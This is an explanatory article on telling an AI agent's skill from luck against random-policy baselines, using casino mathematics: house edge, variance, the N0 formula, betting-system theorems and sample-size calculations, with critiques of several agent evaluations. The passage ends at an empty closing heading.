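# Telling an AI agent's skill from luck in short runs: random-policy baselines, sample sizes and lessons from casino games

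## Background: house edge, random policies and luck in short runs

Researchers who test AI agents in games and simulated businesses often compare the agent with a player that acts at random. An agent that beats the random player has presumably learned something about the task, while one that scores lower seems to be doing worse than chance. The comparison is easy to run and needs no human experts, which helps explain why so many evaluations of language models use it. But in games of chance, and in many games of partial skill, luck in a short run can change a score much more than a difference in ability does. Casino mathematicians have standard methods for calculating how much.

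An evaluator might call an agent worse than chance because it lost more money than a random player over a few sessions of roulette. Published evaluations contain similar verdicts. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents in video games, includes a random agent that played 30 episodes of the fighting game Street Fighter III, and describes the smallest language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as "even worse than a random agent". That model also kept ignoring the required output format, so its score was not the only evidence for the verdict.

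How much luck matters depends on the size of the gap between the players. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a test on modern board games, a player that drew uniformly from the legal moves averaged 0.8% on the arena's score over 60 matches, against 44.6% for a tree-search program, a difference that is obvious without statistics. The gap was much smaller in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025), where the best of four language models won 52.10% of its games against a random opponent, compared with a baseline of 48.96% for a player in the second seat. That gap passed a significance test, but it amounts to about three extra wins in a hundred games, and even a program trained specifically to play cards had improved on random play by only 4.28%. Watching 20 of those UNO games would give almost no indication of which player was the language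 model.

A *policy* is the rule, fixed or random, by which an agent picks its next action. A *random policy* draws each action at random from a stated set with stated probabilities. A *baseline* is a reference policy whose score the evaluator compares with the agent's. A *round* is one bet or hand, and an *episode* is a whole run of rounds from start to stop. An agent is *worse than chance* if its expected score, the average over endlessly many episodes, is lower than that of the stated random policy. The evaluator can't observe expected scores directly and has to judge them from a handful of results, which is harder when individual results vary widely.

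### One bet on red

Roulette suits the purpose because the player has no skill to exercise: no way of sizing or timing the bets changes the expected loss per unit wagered. An American wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, 18 black and 2 green. A player who stakes one unit on red wins one unit if the ball lands in a red pocket and loses the stake otherwise. The *expected value* of the bet is each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up:

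(+1) × 18/38 + (−1) × 20/38 = −2/38 = −0.0526

The player loses 5.26% of the stake on average, and this expected loss per unit wagered is the *house edge*. No single spin costs 5.26% of the stake. Hannum and Cabot (2005), in *Casino Math*, a textbook for casino managers, describe a woman who put $100 through a slot machine with an advertised payback of 98%, got nothing back, and complained to the Nevada regulator that she should have received $98. The regulator explained that 98% was a long-run average, but this never satisfied her.

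Writers on gambling state the house edge as a percentage of either the opening bet or the total wagered, which is the sum of all stakes. In Casino War, a simple card game in which a player who ties with the dealer can put up a second stake, the same average loss is 2.88% of the opening bet but 2.68% of the total wagered. An evaluator who compares two agents by their percentage losses therefore has to check that both percentages use the same base.

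The *standard deviation* measures luck as the typical distance of a single result from the expected value. A win on red is 1.0526 units above the expected value and a loss is 0.9474 units below it. Squaring these distances, weighting each square by its probability and adding the results gives a variance of 0.9972. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.9986 units. On one spin, luck typically moves the player's money by about one unit, while the house edge moves it by about a nineteenth of a unit.

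### Why the edge wins in the end

Over n spins at one unit each, the expected loss is n times the edge. The spins are independent, so their variances add, giving the total a variance of n × 0.9972 and a standard deviation of about √n units. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the expected loss because good and bad spins partly cancel one another, while every spin adds the same amount to the expected loss. With a hundred times as many spins, the expected loss is a hundred times larger but the standard deviation is only ten times larger.

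The table compares the two for a player who always bets one unit on red. Its last column comes from Hannum and Cabot, who count a player as ahead only if the player has made a profit.

| Spins | Expected loss (units) | Standard deviation of the total (units) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 100 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 526.3 | 99.9 | about 1 in 15 million |

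After 100 spins, more than a quarter of players are ahead at a game that none of them can beat in the long run. After 1,000 spins, a profit is unusual but still plausible. It takes somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 spins for the house edge to leave practically every player with a loss.

Unlike the scatter of the total loss, the scatter of the average loss per spin shrinks as n grows. Because the average is the total divided by n, its standard deviation is that of one spin divided by √n. Statisticians call this the *standard error*, the typical distance of an average over many results from its expected value. On red it is about 10 percentage points after 100 spins and 1 point after 10,000. Totals and averages of many independent bets closely follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations of the expected value. Hannum and Cabot calculate this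 95% range for the casino's share of the money wagered on red. After 100 bets it runs from a loss of 14.7% to a gain of 25.2%, and after a million bets from a gain of 5.06% to one of 5.46%.

The average shrinks over a longer run because later results dilute early bad luck, not because they reverse it. In *Game Volatility at Baccarat*, MacDonald (1998), then head of gaming risk management at the casino company Crown, warned managers against expecting results to turn their way after a losing spell. His example is a fair coin that lands heads ten times in a row at the start of 100 throws. The remaining 90 throws should split about 45 to 45, so heads will very probably still lead at the end. Similarly, if an agent loses its first ten bets on red, its expected loss after 100 spins rises from 5.3 units to 14.7. An evaluator who looks only at the final total cannot see that most of the loss came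 from those first ten bets.

The comparison with a random player can now be put in numbers. Let the random policy stake one unit on red or on black, each with probability one half, for an episode of 100 spins. Let the agent play 100 other spins and always choose red. Both have an expected loss of 5.3 units, so the agent is exactly as good as chance. Yet it finishes behind the random player in about 47 of every 100 such comparisons, ahead in another 47, and level in the remaining 6. The typical gap between them is 14 units, well over twice what either expects to lose. (Two independent results scatter around each other more than one result scatters around its expected value, by a factor of √2.)

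A few more episodes don't help much. With five episodes on each side, the standard error is about 4.5 units for each side's average loss per episode and about 6.3 for the difference between the two averages, so luck alone still produces gaps larger than the whole expected loss.

Short runs can also hide the fact that an agent is worse than random. The worst bet on the American layout is the five-number bet, which pays 6 to 1 and has an edge of 7.89%. An agent that always chose it would lose 7.9 units per 100-spin episode on average, compared with 5.3 for the random red-or-black policy. But the results of the five-number bet vary more than twice as widely as those of a bet on red, and over a single episode the agent would finish with more money than the random player roughly 44 times in 100.

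### N0, the point where the loss catches up with luck

Since the expected loss grows with n and the scatter with √n, there is some number of rounds at which the two are equal. Write e for the edge and σ for the standard deviation of one round. Then

n × e = σ × √n, so √n = σ/e, and n = (σ/e)².

Video-poker players call this number N0. *Long Term Index*, a page of the players' group vpFREE, derives it in the same way, but for nearly the opposite purpose to an evaluator's. Its readers look for the rare machines that favor the player and want to know how long they must play before a loss becomes unlikely. For red at American roulette, N0 is exactly 360 spins, and luck typically outweighs the expected loss until that point.

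The share of players who are ahead falls gradually as they play more rounds, with no sudden change at N0. After n rounds, the expected loss equals √(n/N0) standard deviations. At N0 rounds it is one standard deviation, so a player who does one standard deviation better than expected just breaks even, and by the normal curve about 16% of players do better than that. After a quarter of N0, or 90 spins on red, the expected loss is half a standard deviation, and about 30% of players are in profit or level. After four times N0, or 1,440 spins, it is two standard deviations, and only about 2% are.

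For other games, one needs only an edge and a standard deviation. Hannum and Cabot give both for baccarat, where the bet on the banker has an edge of 1.06%. In blackjack, the edge depends on the house rules and on how well the player plays. In *The Wizard of Odds!*, a talk to fellow actuaries, Shackleford (2000) gave typical Las Vegas figures of 0.18% for a game with one deck and 0.40% for a game with six, both assuming basic strategy, the fixed policy that does best for a player who doesn't keep track of the cards. The standard deviation of a blackjack round is roughly 1.1 times the opening stake, a little more than for a bet on red, because players sometimes double their stake or split a pair into two hands, and because an ace with a ten-valued card pays 3 to 2. The table also includes a simple slot machine that returns three times the stake with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise.

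| Bet | House edge | Standard deviation of one round (units) | N0 (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, 3 times the stake with probability 0.3 | 10% | 1.37 | about 190 |
| Roulette, red or black | 5.26% | 1.00 | 360 |
| Baccarat, banker | 1.06% | 0.93 | about 7,700 |
| Roulette, single number | 5.26% | 5.76 | about 12,000 |
| Blackjack, basic strategy, six decks | 0.40% | 1.1 | about 76,000 |
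| Blackjack, basic strategy, one deck | 0.18% | 1.1 | about 370,000 |

The formula squares the edge, which accounts for most of the spread in the last column. Baccarat results vary about as much per round as those of a bet on red, but the edge is a fifth as large, so N0 is more than twenty times as long. For blackjack, N0 is in the hundreds of thousands only under the best rules; at the 0.5% edge that Hannum and Cabot consider representative of expert play, it is about 48,000 hands. The values on the video-poker players' list range even more widely, from 26,000 hands for one common machine to 175 million for another whose expected return is very close to break-even.

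In blackjack, too, a real difference in skill can be small compared with luck. Hannum and Cabot estimate that the casino's edge over the average player is about 2%, four times its edge over an expert. Over 100 hands, the expert saves 1.5 units on average, but luck moves each player's total by about 11 units. It is therefore not unusual for the expert to lose more than the average player over 100 hands.

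The same calculation applies to players who have an edge over the house. Shackleford said that even the best card counters have an advantage of about 1% and could lose money over a whole month. With a standard deviation of 1.1 units, a 1% advantage has an N0 of about 12,000 hands. That is 80 hours of play at 150 hands an hour, a pace that a player reaches only when alone with the dealer. Card counters also vary their stakes, so their results vary more than this standard deviation implies.

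### Rare large prizes

Bets on red and on a single number have the same house edge, but the N0 of the single number is 33 times as long because its prize is much larger. A winning number pays 35 to 1. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so this one result supplies nearly all of it, even though it comes up on average only once in 38 spins. After 100 spins, a player who backs a single number has a 49% chance of being ahead, compared with 27% for a player on red. After 1,000 spins, the chances are about 40% and 4.5%. After 10,000 spins, about 18% of single-number players are still ahead, while practically nobody on red is.

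This effect is much larger in slot machines. Hannum and Cabot list the prizes for several hypothetical machines that all return about 95% of the money wagered. The top prize is 2,000 times the stake on one machine and 100,000 times the stake on another, where it comes up once in 884,736 pulls on average. The book's volatility figures imply a standard deviation of about 13 units per pull and an N0 of about 57,000 pulls for the first machine, compared with about 106 units and 3.7 million pulls for the second.

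Short runs on the second machine give scattered results, and most of them also understate its payback. The jackpot alone accounts for 11.3 percentage points of the machine's 94.5% payback, but about 99 out of 100 players who each pull 10,000 times never hit it. Those players are in effect playing a machine with a payback of 83%. The rare run that includes a jackpot makes the machine look far better than it is.

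An evaluator who estimates the scatter from the observed results will also get the scatter wrong. Without the jackpot, the payouts on this machine have a standard deviation of about 4.4 units, and using that figure would make the error bars about 24 times too narrow. After 10,000 pulls, the evaluator would typically find a payback near 83% with a standard error of 4.4 points, and would wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that the true payback is below 94.5%. The normal curve cannot be relied on here, because averages follow it only once the run is long enough for the rare prize to have come up many times.

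The jackpot can distort a comparison between an agent and a random policy. If one of them hits it, that one finishes about 100,000 units ahead, whatever either did on the other pulls. If neither hits it, the comparison leaves out the event that supplies about an eighth of what the machine pays back.

### How casinos decide when results should match the theory

Casino managers face the reverse of the evaluator's problem, because they know each game's edge and want to know when the takings should reflect it. According to MacDonald, analysts and senior managers often ask "when will we hit our theoretical win percentage?", generally when results have been poor.

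The standard answer starts from the standard error. A manager chooses a tolerance E, the acceptable distance between the actual and the theoretical win percentage, and a confidence level, which fixes a number of standard errors z (1.96 for 95% confidence, 2.33 for 98%). Setting z × σ/√n equal to E and solving for n gives

n = (z × σ / E)².

Hannum and Cabot apply this to baccarat, using a standard deviation of 0.94 units and an edge of 1.15% for a mixture of bets on the banker and the player. The casino needs about 1.5 million hands to be 95% sure that its win percentage will be within 0.15 points of the theoretical one. For a tolerance of 0.04 points at 98% confidence, MacDonald calculated 33,082,359 hands. At a flat stake of $200,000, on the scale of the largest gamblers, the bets would total $6.6 trillion. Hannum and Cabot need only about 30 million hands for the same precision because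 they include ties, which add to n without adding scatter, while MacDonald counts only hands that someone wins.

A manager may simply want the casino not to lose. Setting the tolerance E equal to the edge reduces the same formula to z² × N0. For this mixture of baccarat bets, N0 is about 6,700 hands, so the casino has a 97.5% chance of being ahead after about 25,700 hands (1.96² × N0). An 80% chance takes only 4,740 hands, and a 99.5% chance takes 44,340.

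Tens of thousands of hands are enough to establish that baccarat players lose money, but estimating how much they lose to within a few hundredths of a percentage point takes tens of millions. When evaluating agents, showing that one policy loses slightly more than another with nearly the same edge also takes the larger sample.

All these counts assume equal stakes. When stakes vary, the few largest bets account for most of the luck in the result, so the run behaves like a shorter one with equal stakes. The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* (2021), guidance for online casinos in Great Britain, warns that play at the maximum stake can outweigh play at the minimum and suggests measuring each stake level separately.

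The guidance also shows how a regulator judges a shortfall, using the example of a game designed to pay back 91.68% that has paid back 90.42% over a month. Whether this shortfall of 1.26 points matters depends on how many games people have played. With a standard deviation of 5.6 times the stake, the 95% tolerance is 4.9 points on either side after 50,000 games and about 1.7 points after 400,000, so the shortfall is within tolerance at either count. After a million games the tolerance narrows to 1.1 points, and the same shortfall would call for an investigation. Even then, the regulator does not treat one reading outside the range as proof of a fault, because a game that works correctly will fall outside a 95% range about once in 20 checks.

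Short windows can also hide a steady loss. Hannum and Cabot describe a slot-machine operator who checked each month whether each machine's takings fell within the range expected from chance. Dishonest employees worked out how much they could steal without pushing the takings outside that range, and stole that much. Quarterly and yearly checks would have exposed them, because the thefts were a constant share of the takings, while the range narrows in percentage terms as the number of plays grows.

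For some games, the Gambling Commission proposes checks other than comparing returns. Large jackpots are so rare that it doubts whether operators can usefully measure their payback, so it proposes that they check how often jackpots occur and how large they are. In blackjack and poker, players' choices affect the return, so a low payback may only mean that people have played badly. For these games, the Commission wants operators to monitor how often each possible outcome occurs, which players' skill does not affect.

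## Why no betting rule changes the expected result per unit wagered

The calculations so far assumed equal stakes over a fixed number of rounds. Few gamblers play that way, and an AI agent that chooses its own bets may not either. Gamblers raise the stake after a loss or a win, sit out some rounds, and quit when they are ahead or out of money. A *betting rule* sets the size of each stake and a *stopping rule* sets when to quit, both based on what has happened so far. In a game with a constant house edge, no combination of the two changes the expected loss per unit wagered, although a player can use them to get almost any chance of finishing with a profit.

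### The exact result

Let h be the house edge, and suppose that it is the same in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The player may set each stake from the earlier results, and may add coin flips or whims of any kind, but cannot see the coming result. Then, for any suitable stopping rule,

expected net result = −h × expected total wagered.

On red at American roulette, h is 1/19. A player whose wagers total 190 units on average therefore loses 10 units on average, whether they make many small bets or a few large ones.

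The equation describes averages over many episodes. Ethier and Stefanello (2025), in *Long-Term Behavior of Casino Games*, proved a counterpart for a single endless run. If stakes stay within a fixed maximum and the average stake does not shrink to zero, the player's total profit divided by the total wagered tends to −h with probability one. In a real casino, the table's minimum and maximum bets ensure both conditions, provided that the player keeps betting.

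### From an axiom to a theorem

The applied mathematician Richard von Mises made part of this result an axiom. In 1919 he proposed that probability theory should study infinite random sequences, which he called collectives. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen) describes his two axioms for a sequence of coin tosses. The first requires the share of heads to approach a limit. The second requires the same limit in every infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule, which decides whether to include each toss using only the tosses before it. A sequence that alternates heads and tails, starting with heads, satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because a player who bets on heads at every odd-numbered toss always wins.

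An axiom only assumes that such systems fail on random sequences. In 1936 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved it for independent trials with a fixed probability of success. He showed that the trials a selection rule picks out have the same distribution as the original sequence, so choosing which spins to bet on does not help.

Under a selection rule, a gambler chooses only whether to bet, but real systems also vary the stake. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) credits the French mathematician Jean Ville with the objection that a collective could withstand every selection rule and still be vulnerable to a system that varies the stake. Ville called such a system a martingale, and his work inspired Doob's more general theory. A *martingale* now means a running total whose expected next value equals its present value. Gamblers also use the word for betting systems,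 especially the *doubling system*, in which the player doubles the stake after every loss.

### The proof

Write Bₖ for the stake in round k and Xₖ for the profit per unit staked in that round. After n rounds, the net result is Sₙ = B₁X₁ + … + BₙXₙ and the total wagered is Wₙ = B₁ + … + Bₙ. The proof follows the sum

Mₙ = Sₙ + h × Wₙ,

which is the player's net result with the house's expected share added back.

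The player fixes the stake B before each round, and the profit per unit has expected value −h whatever happened earlier. The round therefore changes the net result by −hB on average. It also adds B to the total wagered, which raises the second term of M by exactly hB. The two changes cancel on average, so M is a martingale.

The proof treats a player who has stopped as one who keeps staking zero, a convention that Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* also uses. Because the decision to stop depends only on the past, stopping is then part of the betting rule, and M is still a martingale. If no episode can last longer than T rounds, the final value of M is the sum of at most T changes, each with expected value zero. M starts at zero, so its expected final value is also zero. So the expected net result plus h times the expected total wagered is zero, which is the equation above.

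The last step follows from the *optional stopping theorem*, which guarantees, under certain conditions, that the expected value of a martingale when play stops equals its starting value. One sufficient condition is that the number of rounds has a fixed maximum and each stake has a finite expected value. Another is that the stakes have an upper limit and the number of rounds has a finite expected value. In this second case, each round changes M by at most some constant, so after N rounds M is at most N times that constant away from zero. Because the expected value of N is finite, very long episodes are too rare to shift the average away from zero.

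An evaluation meets the first condition if it gives the agent a finite balance, allows no credit and caps the number of rounds. A gambler who bets at least the table minimum every round and plays until they go broke or reach a fixed target meets the second, because a long enough losing streak ends the episode and the expected wait for such a streak is finite.

### Doubling without a limit

The theorem's conditions matter because a player with no limit on money or time can expect a profit from the doubling system. The player stakes one unit on red, doubles the stake after each loss, and stops at the first win. If the first win comes on spin n, it pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ units and the earlier losses add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, so the profit is always one unit. Red eventually comes up with probability one, so the expected net result is +1 unit despite the house edge.

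This player violates both conditions. The number of spins has no maximum, and although the expected number is only about 2.1, the stake has no upper limit either. The player reaches the nth bet with probability (20/38)ⁿ⁻¹ and then stakes 2ⁿ⁻¹ units, so this bet contributes (20/19)ⁿ⁻¹ units to the expected total wagered. These contributions grow without limit as n increases, so the expected total is infinite and the right-hand side of the equation has no finite value.

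Ethier and Stefanello use the doubling system as a counterexample to their own long-run result. A player who doubles after each loss and returns to one unit after each win is ahead after every win, although the game favors the house. With a table limit, the ratio of profit to total wagered again tends to −h, where h is the house edge. McDonald's *Notes on Doubling Strategies* (2006) makes the point that a fair gamble also acquires a positive expected value when the player has unlimited time and funds.

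Raising the limit does not bring a real player closer to the certain profit, which only a player with no limit at all can get. *The martingale index* (Dimitrov and Shafer, 2025) gives the expected result of a doubling session with at most N bets as 1 − (1 + h)ᴺ. On red, that is −0.43 units for seven bets, −0.67 for ten and −1.79 for twenty. Each further doubling makes a failed session rarer but the average session worse.

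### Doubling with 127 units

Bets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units add up to 127, so a player who brings 127 units can double at most six times. The table lists every way a session on red can end.

| How the session ends | Probability | Total wagered (units) | Net result (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on the 1st bet | 47.4% | 1 | +1 |
| Win on the 2nd bet | 24.9% | 3 | +1 |
| Win on the 3rd bet | 13.1% | 7 | +1 |
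| Win on the 4th bet | 6.9% | 15 | +1 |
| Win on the 5th bet | 3.6% | 31 | +1 |
| Win on the 6th bet | 1.9% | 63 | +1 |
| Win on the 7th bet | 1.0% | 127 | +1 |
| Seven losses | 1.1% | 127 | −127 |

The player wins one unit in 98.9% of sessions and loses 127 units in the other 1.1%. The expected result is 0.98881 × 1 − 0.01119 × 127 = −0.432 units per session. The average total wagered, with each possible total weighted by its probability, is 8.21 units. The expected loss of 0.432 units is 5.26% of that average, consistent with the theorem.

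A session lasts 2.1 spins on average, and a player staking one unit per spin would lose about 0.11 units. The doubling player loses nearly four times as much per spin because the average stake is nearly four times as large.

An observer would need a long time to notice the loss. About 80% of players who try 20 sessions win all 20, and a player has an even chance of winning 61 in a row. The standard deviation of a session is 13.5 units, which gives an N0 of about 970 sessions, or some 2,000 spins, compared with 360 spins for equal stakes on red. A short sample can miss the rare losing session, just as it can miss a slot machine's rare jackpot, so an evaluator who estimates the standard deviation from 20 winning sessions gets zero.

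Averaging the percentage returns of separate sessions can also mislead. If the evaluator divides each session's result by the amount wagered in it, a win on the first bet counts as +100%, a win on the second as +33%, and seven losses as −100%. The average over all sessions is +57%, in a game with an expected loss of 5.26% of every unit staked. The average is so high because quick wins involve much smaller stakes than losing sessions, yet every session gets equal weight. Dimitrov and Shafer designed their martingale index to measure this effect in gambling and finance, where traders and managers also tend to put up more money when they are losing. An evaluator can avoid the error by dividing the total result over all episodes by the total amount staked.

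### Reaching a target

A betting rule can change the total wagered, the scatter of the results, and the chance of reaching a target. The theorem connects the first and the last of these. Take a player who has 100 units and plays red until the money either reaches 200 or is gone. If P is the probability of success, the expected final fortune is 200P and the expected net result is 200P − 100. Setting this equal to −h times the expected total wagered gives

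P = 1/2 − h × (expected total wagered) / 200.

The betting rule affects the chance of success only through the average amount wagered. A player who stakes all 100 units on one spin wagers exactly 100, so the chance of success is 18/38, or 47.4%.

For a player who stakes one unit at a time, the chance comes from a calculation known as the gambler's ruin. Let p be the probability of winning a bet, q = 1 − p, and f(x) the probability of reaching the target a from a fortune of x. After one bet, the fortune is either x + 1 or x − 1, so

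f(x) = p × f(x + 1) + q × f(x − 1), with f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1.

Trying f(x) = rˣ leads to the quadratic pr² − r + q = 0, whose solutions are r = 1 and r = q/p. The combination that fits both end points is

f(x) = ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1).

On red, q/p is 10/9. For x = 100 and a = 200, the formula reduces to 1/((10/9)¹⁰⁰ + 1), which is about 1 in 38,000, or 0.003%. The player makes about 1,900 bets on average and almost always loses everything.

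The same formula covers other fixed stakes. For instance, playing from 100 to 200 units in bets of ten is the same as playing from 10 to 20 in bets of one.

| Stake per bet (units) | Chance of reaching 200 | Average number of bets | Average total wagered (units) | Expected loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.4% | 1 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 44.8% | 4 | 199 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 39.6% | 16 | 395 | 20.8 |
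| 10 | 25.9% | 92 | 918 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 1,900 | 1,900 | 100.0 |

In every row, the expected loss is 5.26% of the total wagered. Small stakes do badly here because the player has to wager so much before going broke or reaching the target.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when each bet favors the house, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a target than *bold play*. A bold player stakes either the whole fortune or the amount still needed to reach the target, whichever is smaller. Starting with 50 units, the bold player needs two wins in a row to reach 200, and the chance of that is p², or 22.4%. Starting with 150 units, the player stakes 50 and, after a loss, can stake the remaining 100, so the total chance is p + qp, or 72.3%. In a fair game the two chances would be 25% and 75%.

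Siegrist's proof that bold play is optimal resembles the proof of the main theorem. Let V(x) be the bold player's chance of success from a fortune of x. Suppose that departing from bold play for a single bet, and then returning to it, never helps:

p × V(x + y) + q × V(x − y) ≤ V(x) for every permitted stake y.

Then V at the player's current fortune cannot rise on average from one bet to the next, whatever strategy the player follows. At the end of play, V is 1 if the player has reached the target and 0 if the player is broke, so its expected final value is the strategy's chance of success. That chance can therefore be no greater than V at the starting fortune. Siegrist proves the inequality for bold play by induction for fortunes that are halves, quarters, eighths and so on of the target, and extends it to all others by continuity.

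Siegrist describes infinitely many optimal strategies besides bold play, some of which use smaller bets and can last much longer. Since they all have the same chance of success as bold play, they must also wager the same amount on average.

A table limit can change which bets give a player the best chance of reaching a target, as Schweinsberg (2004) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Staking as much as the limit allows is still optimal if the limit is a third, a quarter or any smaller unit fraction of the target, but it can fail for other limits. Suppose the target is 200, the limit is 60 and the player has 99 units. After losing a bet of 60, the player has 39 left, and three wins bring that only to 78, 138 and 198. After losing 59, the player has 40, and three wins bring that to exactly 200. The smaller bet is better when wins are rare enough. Schweinsberg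 proved that, if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, some departure from bold play improves the chance of success in every game that favors the house. These changes in bet size do not alter the expected loss per unit wagered.

### Why the share of winning episodes says little about skill

The share of episodes an agent finishes ahead is an unreliable measure of its skill. In roulette, where no bet on red is better than any other, that share can be 0.003% for one player and 98.9% for another if they differ only in how much they stake and when they stop.

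Less reckless rules than doubling also produce frequent wins. Dimitrov and Shafer simulated roulette players who always staked one unit and stopped once they were one unit ahead or had made 50 bets. More than 80% of them finished with a profit. In the d'Alembert, a nineteenth-century system, the player adds one unit to the stake after each loss and subtracts one after each win, never going below one unit. At American roulette, players who used it with a modest target finished ahead more than 90% of the time. The system was popular because its stakes rise slowly, which makes the danger of a large loss harder to see than with doubling.

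Other systems produce many losing episodes and a few large wins. Ethier and Stefanello examined one such system in detail to check a story from *Thirteen against the Bank*, a 1976 book by Norman Leigh. According to Leigh, a team of 13 English men and women won 800,000 francs in eight days at the casino in Nice in 1966. They bet on even-money chances such as red, black, odd and even, where the French rules cut the house edge to 1/74, or 1.35%.

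The team used the reverse Labouchere system. Each player begins with the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and stakes the sum of its first and last numbers. After a win, the player adds the amount won to the end of the list, and after a loss, crosses out the first and last numbers. When the list is empty, or the next stake would exceed the table limit of 2,600 francs, the player starts again. The player loses about 10 francs on a run that empties the list and wins thousands on a run that reaches the table limit.

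Ethier and Stefanello simulated one million eight-day visits, with six players betting at once on 360 decisions a day. The average visit lost about 5,600 francs on 413,000 francs wagered, or 1.351%, which matches the house edge to three decimal places. Still, 26.8% of the visits were profitable. The system could easily have produced a winning week, but a win as large as Leigh reported was far less likely. His team supposedly completed 27 of the large winning runs, whereas the most in any simulated visit was 9 and the average was 1.5. Using an approximation they consider plausible but have not proved, Ethier and Stefanello put the probability of 27 or more below 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ and conclude that the book is fiction. To reach that conclusion, they needed to know the stakes, the table limit and the number of decisions as well as the win-or-loss record.

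### Bet size in simulated blackjack

When the expected return per unit is negative, a player who must play a fixed number of hands minimizes the expected loss by betting the minimum allowed on every hand. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) states this as a theorem about blackjack dealt from an endless supply of cards. The expected loss on each hand is the edge times the expected stake, so the expected loss over all the hands is smallest when the total wagered is smallest. Bold play calls for the largest possible bets for the same reason, because a player who has to reach a target wagers less in total by betting large.

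Song also tested the theorem by simulation. With the optimal playing policy, which Song computed exactly, the house edge was 0.161% of the opening stake. Each of 30 trials started with 10,000 units and ran for 5,000 hands. Betting the maximum of 100 units on every hand would therefore give an expected loss of 0.00161 × 100 × 5,000 = 805 units per trial, but Song reports an average net profit of 1,693 units.

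Luck alone could produce a discrepancy of this size. If the standard deviation of a hand is 1.1 times the opening stake, one trial has a standard deviation of 1.1 × 100 × √5,000, or about 7,800 units. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of about 1,400 units for the average. Song's rules allow up to four split hands and doubling after a split, so the true standard error is probably nearer 1,500. The reported profit is 2,498 units above the expected result, or about 1.7 standard errors. A result at least that far from the expected value, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten.

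The way lost bankrolls were counted appears to matter even more. The same row of results gives an average loss of 0.5337 units per hand, or 2,668 units over 5,000 hands, rather than a profit of 1,693. The simulation restored a player's bankroll to 10,000 units whenever it ran out, which happened an average of 0.43 times per trial. The profit figure seems to leave out those lost bankrolls, worth about 4,333 units per trial. Subtracting them gives a loss of 2,640, close to the figure implied by the loss per hand. That loss is about 1.2 standard errors larger than the theory predicts, which is unremarkable.

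Even with correct accounting, an experiment of this size could not reliably show that large bets lose money. The expected loss of 805 units is only a little over half a standard error, so nearly 30% of such experiments would end with a genuine average profit. Song's other test, a search over stakes from 1 to 100 with 2,000 hands at each, correctly picked the minimum stake but could easily have picked another. Over 2,000 hands, the expected loss is 3.2 times the stake, while the standard deviation is about 49 times the stake. The theorem is established by its proof, and these simulations are not evidence for or against it.

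### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof assumes that every bet has the same edge and that the player knows nothing about the coming result when setting the stake. Gamblers who beat casinos have found games in which one of these assumptions is false.

In blackjack dealt from a real deck, the cards already dealt change the odds for the next hand. A card counter tracks them and bets more when the remaining cards favor the player. This improves the expected result per unit wagered, because the expected total is the sum of each hand's edge times its stake. If the player has a 1% advantage in one hand out of five and a 1% disadvantage in the others, equal stakes lose an average of 0.6% of the total wagered, while staking ten units on the good hands and one on the others wins about 0.43%. With Song's endless supply of cards, every card has the same probabilities whatever came before, so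 no hand offers better odds than another when the player places the bet.

Roulette has a constant edge only if every pocket is equally likely and the player cannot predict the ball. A bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so it breaks even if the number comes up once in 36 spins instead of the usual once in 38. If a faulty wheel made one number come up once in 35 spins, a player who bet on it would have an advantage of 2.9%. *The Mathematics of Gambling* (Thorp, 1984) reports that wheels are sometimes faulty enough for players to beat them.

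Thorp, who also devised a card-counting system for blackjack, tried to exploit well-made wheels too. In 1955, when he was a physics student, he discussed roulette with friends who agreed that mathematical betting systems were impossible. He reasoned that a mechanically perfect wheel ought to be predictable. Casinos generally accepted bets for some time after the croupier had launched the ball, so an observer could time the ball and the wheel, and a hidden computer could estimate where the ball would land. Thorp later worked on the project with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, using a full-sized wheel. The ball bounces too erratically for anyone to predict the exact pocket, but predicting the right part of the wheel would be enough to make a profit. The theorem does not cover a bet placed with that knowledge, because its expected value is no longer −h.

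A game may also offer bets with different edges. At some French roulette tables, a player on an even-money bet gets half the stake back when the ball lands on zero. The edge is then 1/74 on those bets and 1/37 on all others. Ethier and Stefanello show that the long-run loss per unit must lie between the two, depending on how the player divides the money. On the American layout, a player who splits the total wagered equally between red and the five-number bet loses 6.58% of it on average, compared with 5.26% for a player who bets only on red. Choosing between such bets is a small skill that affects the expected loss per unit, while the size and timing of the bets do not.

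Some games let the player raise the stake partway through a round. In blackjack, the player can double or split after seeing the first cards. In Three Card Poker, the player sees three cards, then either gives up the opening stake or adds a second one of equal size. Ethier and Stefanello call these compound games and treat them separately. The extra stake depends on part of the current result, so the edge depends on how well the player decides when to raise.

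The theorem still covers the opening bets if the playing policy is fixed and the cards are fresh for every hand, because a whole hand then counts as one round with a constant expected loss per unit of the opening bet. In such a game, a blackjack player whose average play leads to an expected loss of 2% of each opening bet can't reduce that percentage by changing the bet size, and has to play the hands better to get closer to the expert's 0.5%.

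## What a random-policy baseline measures

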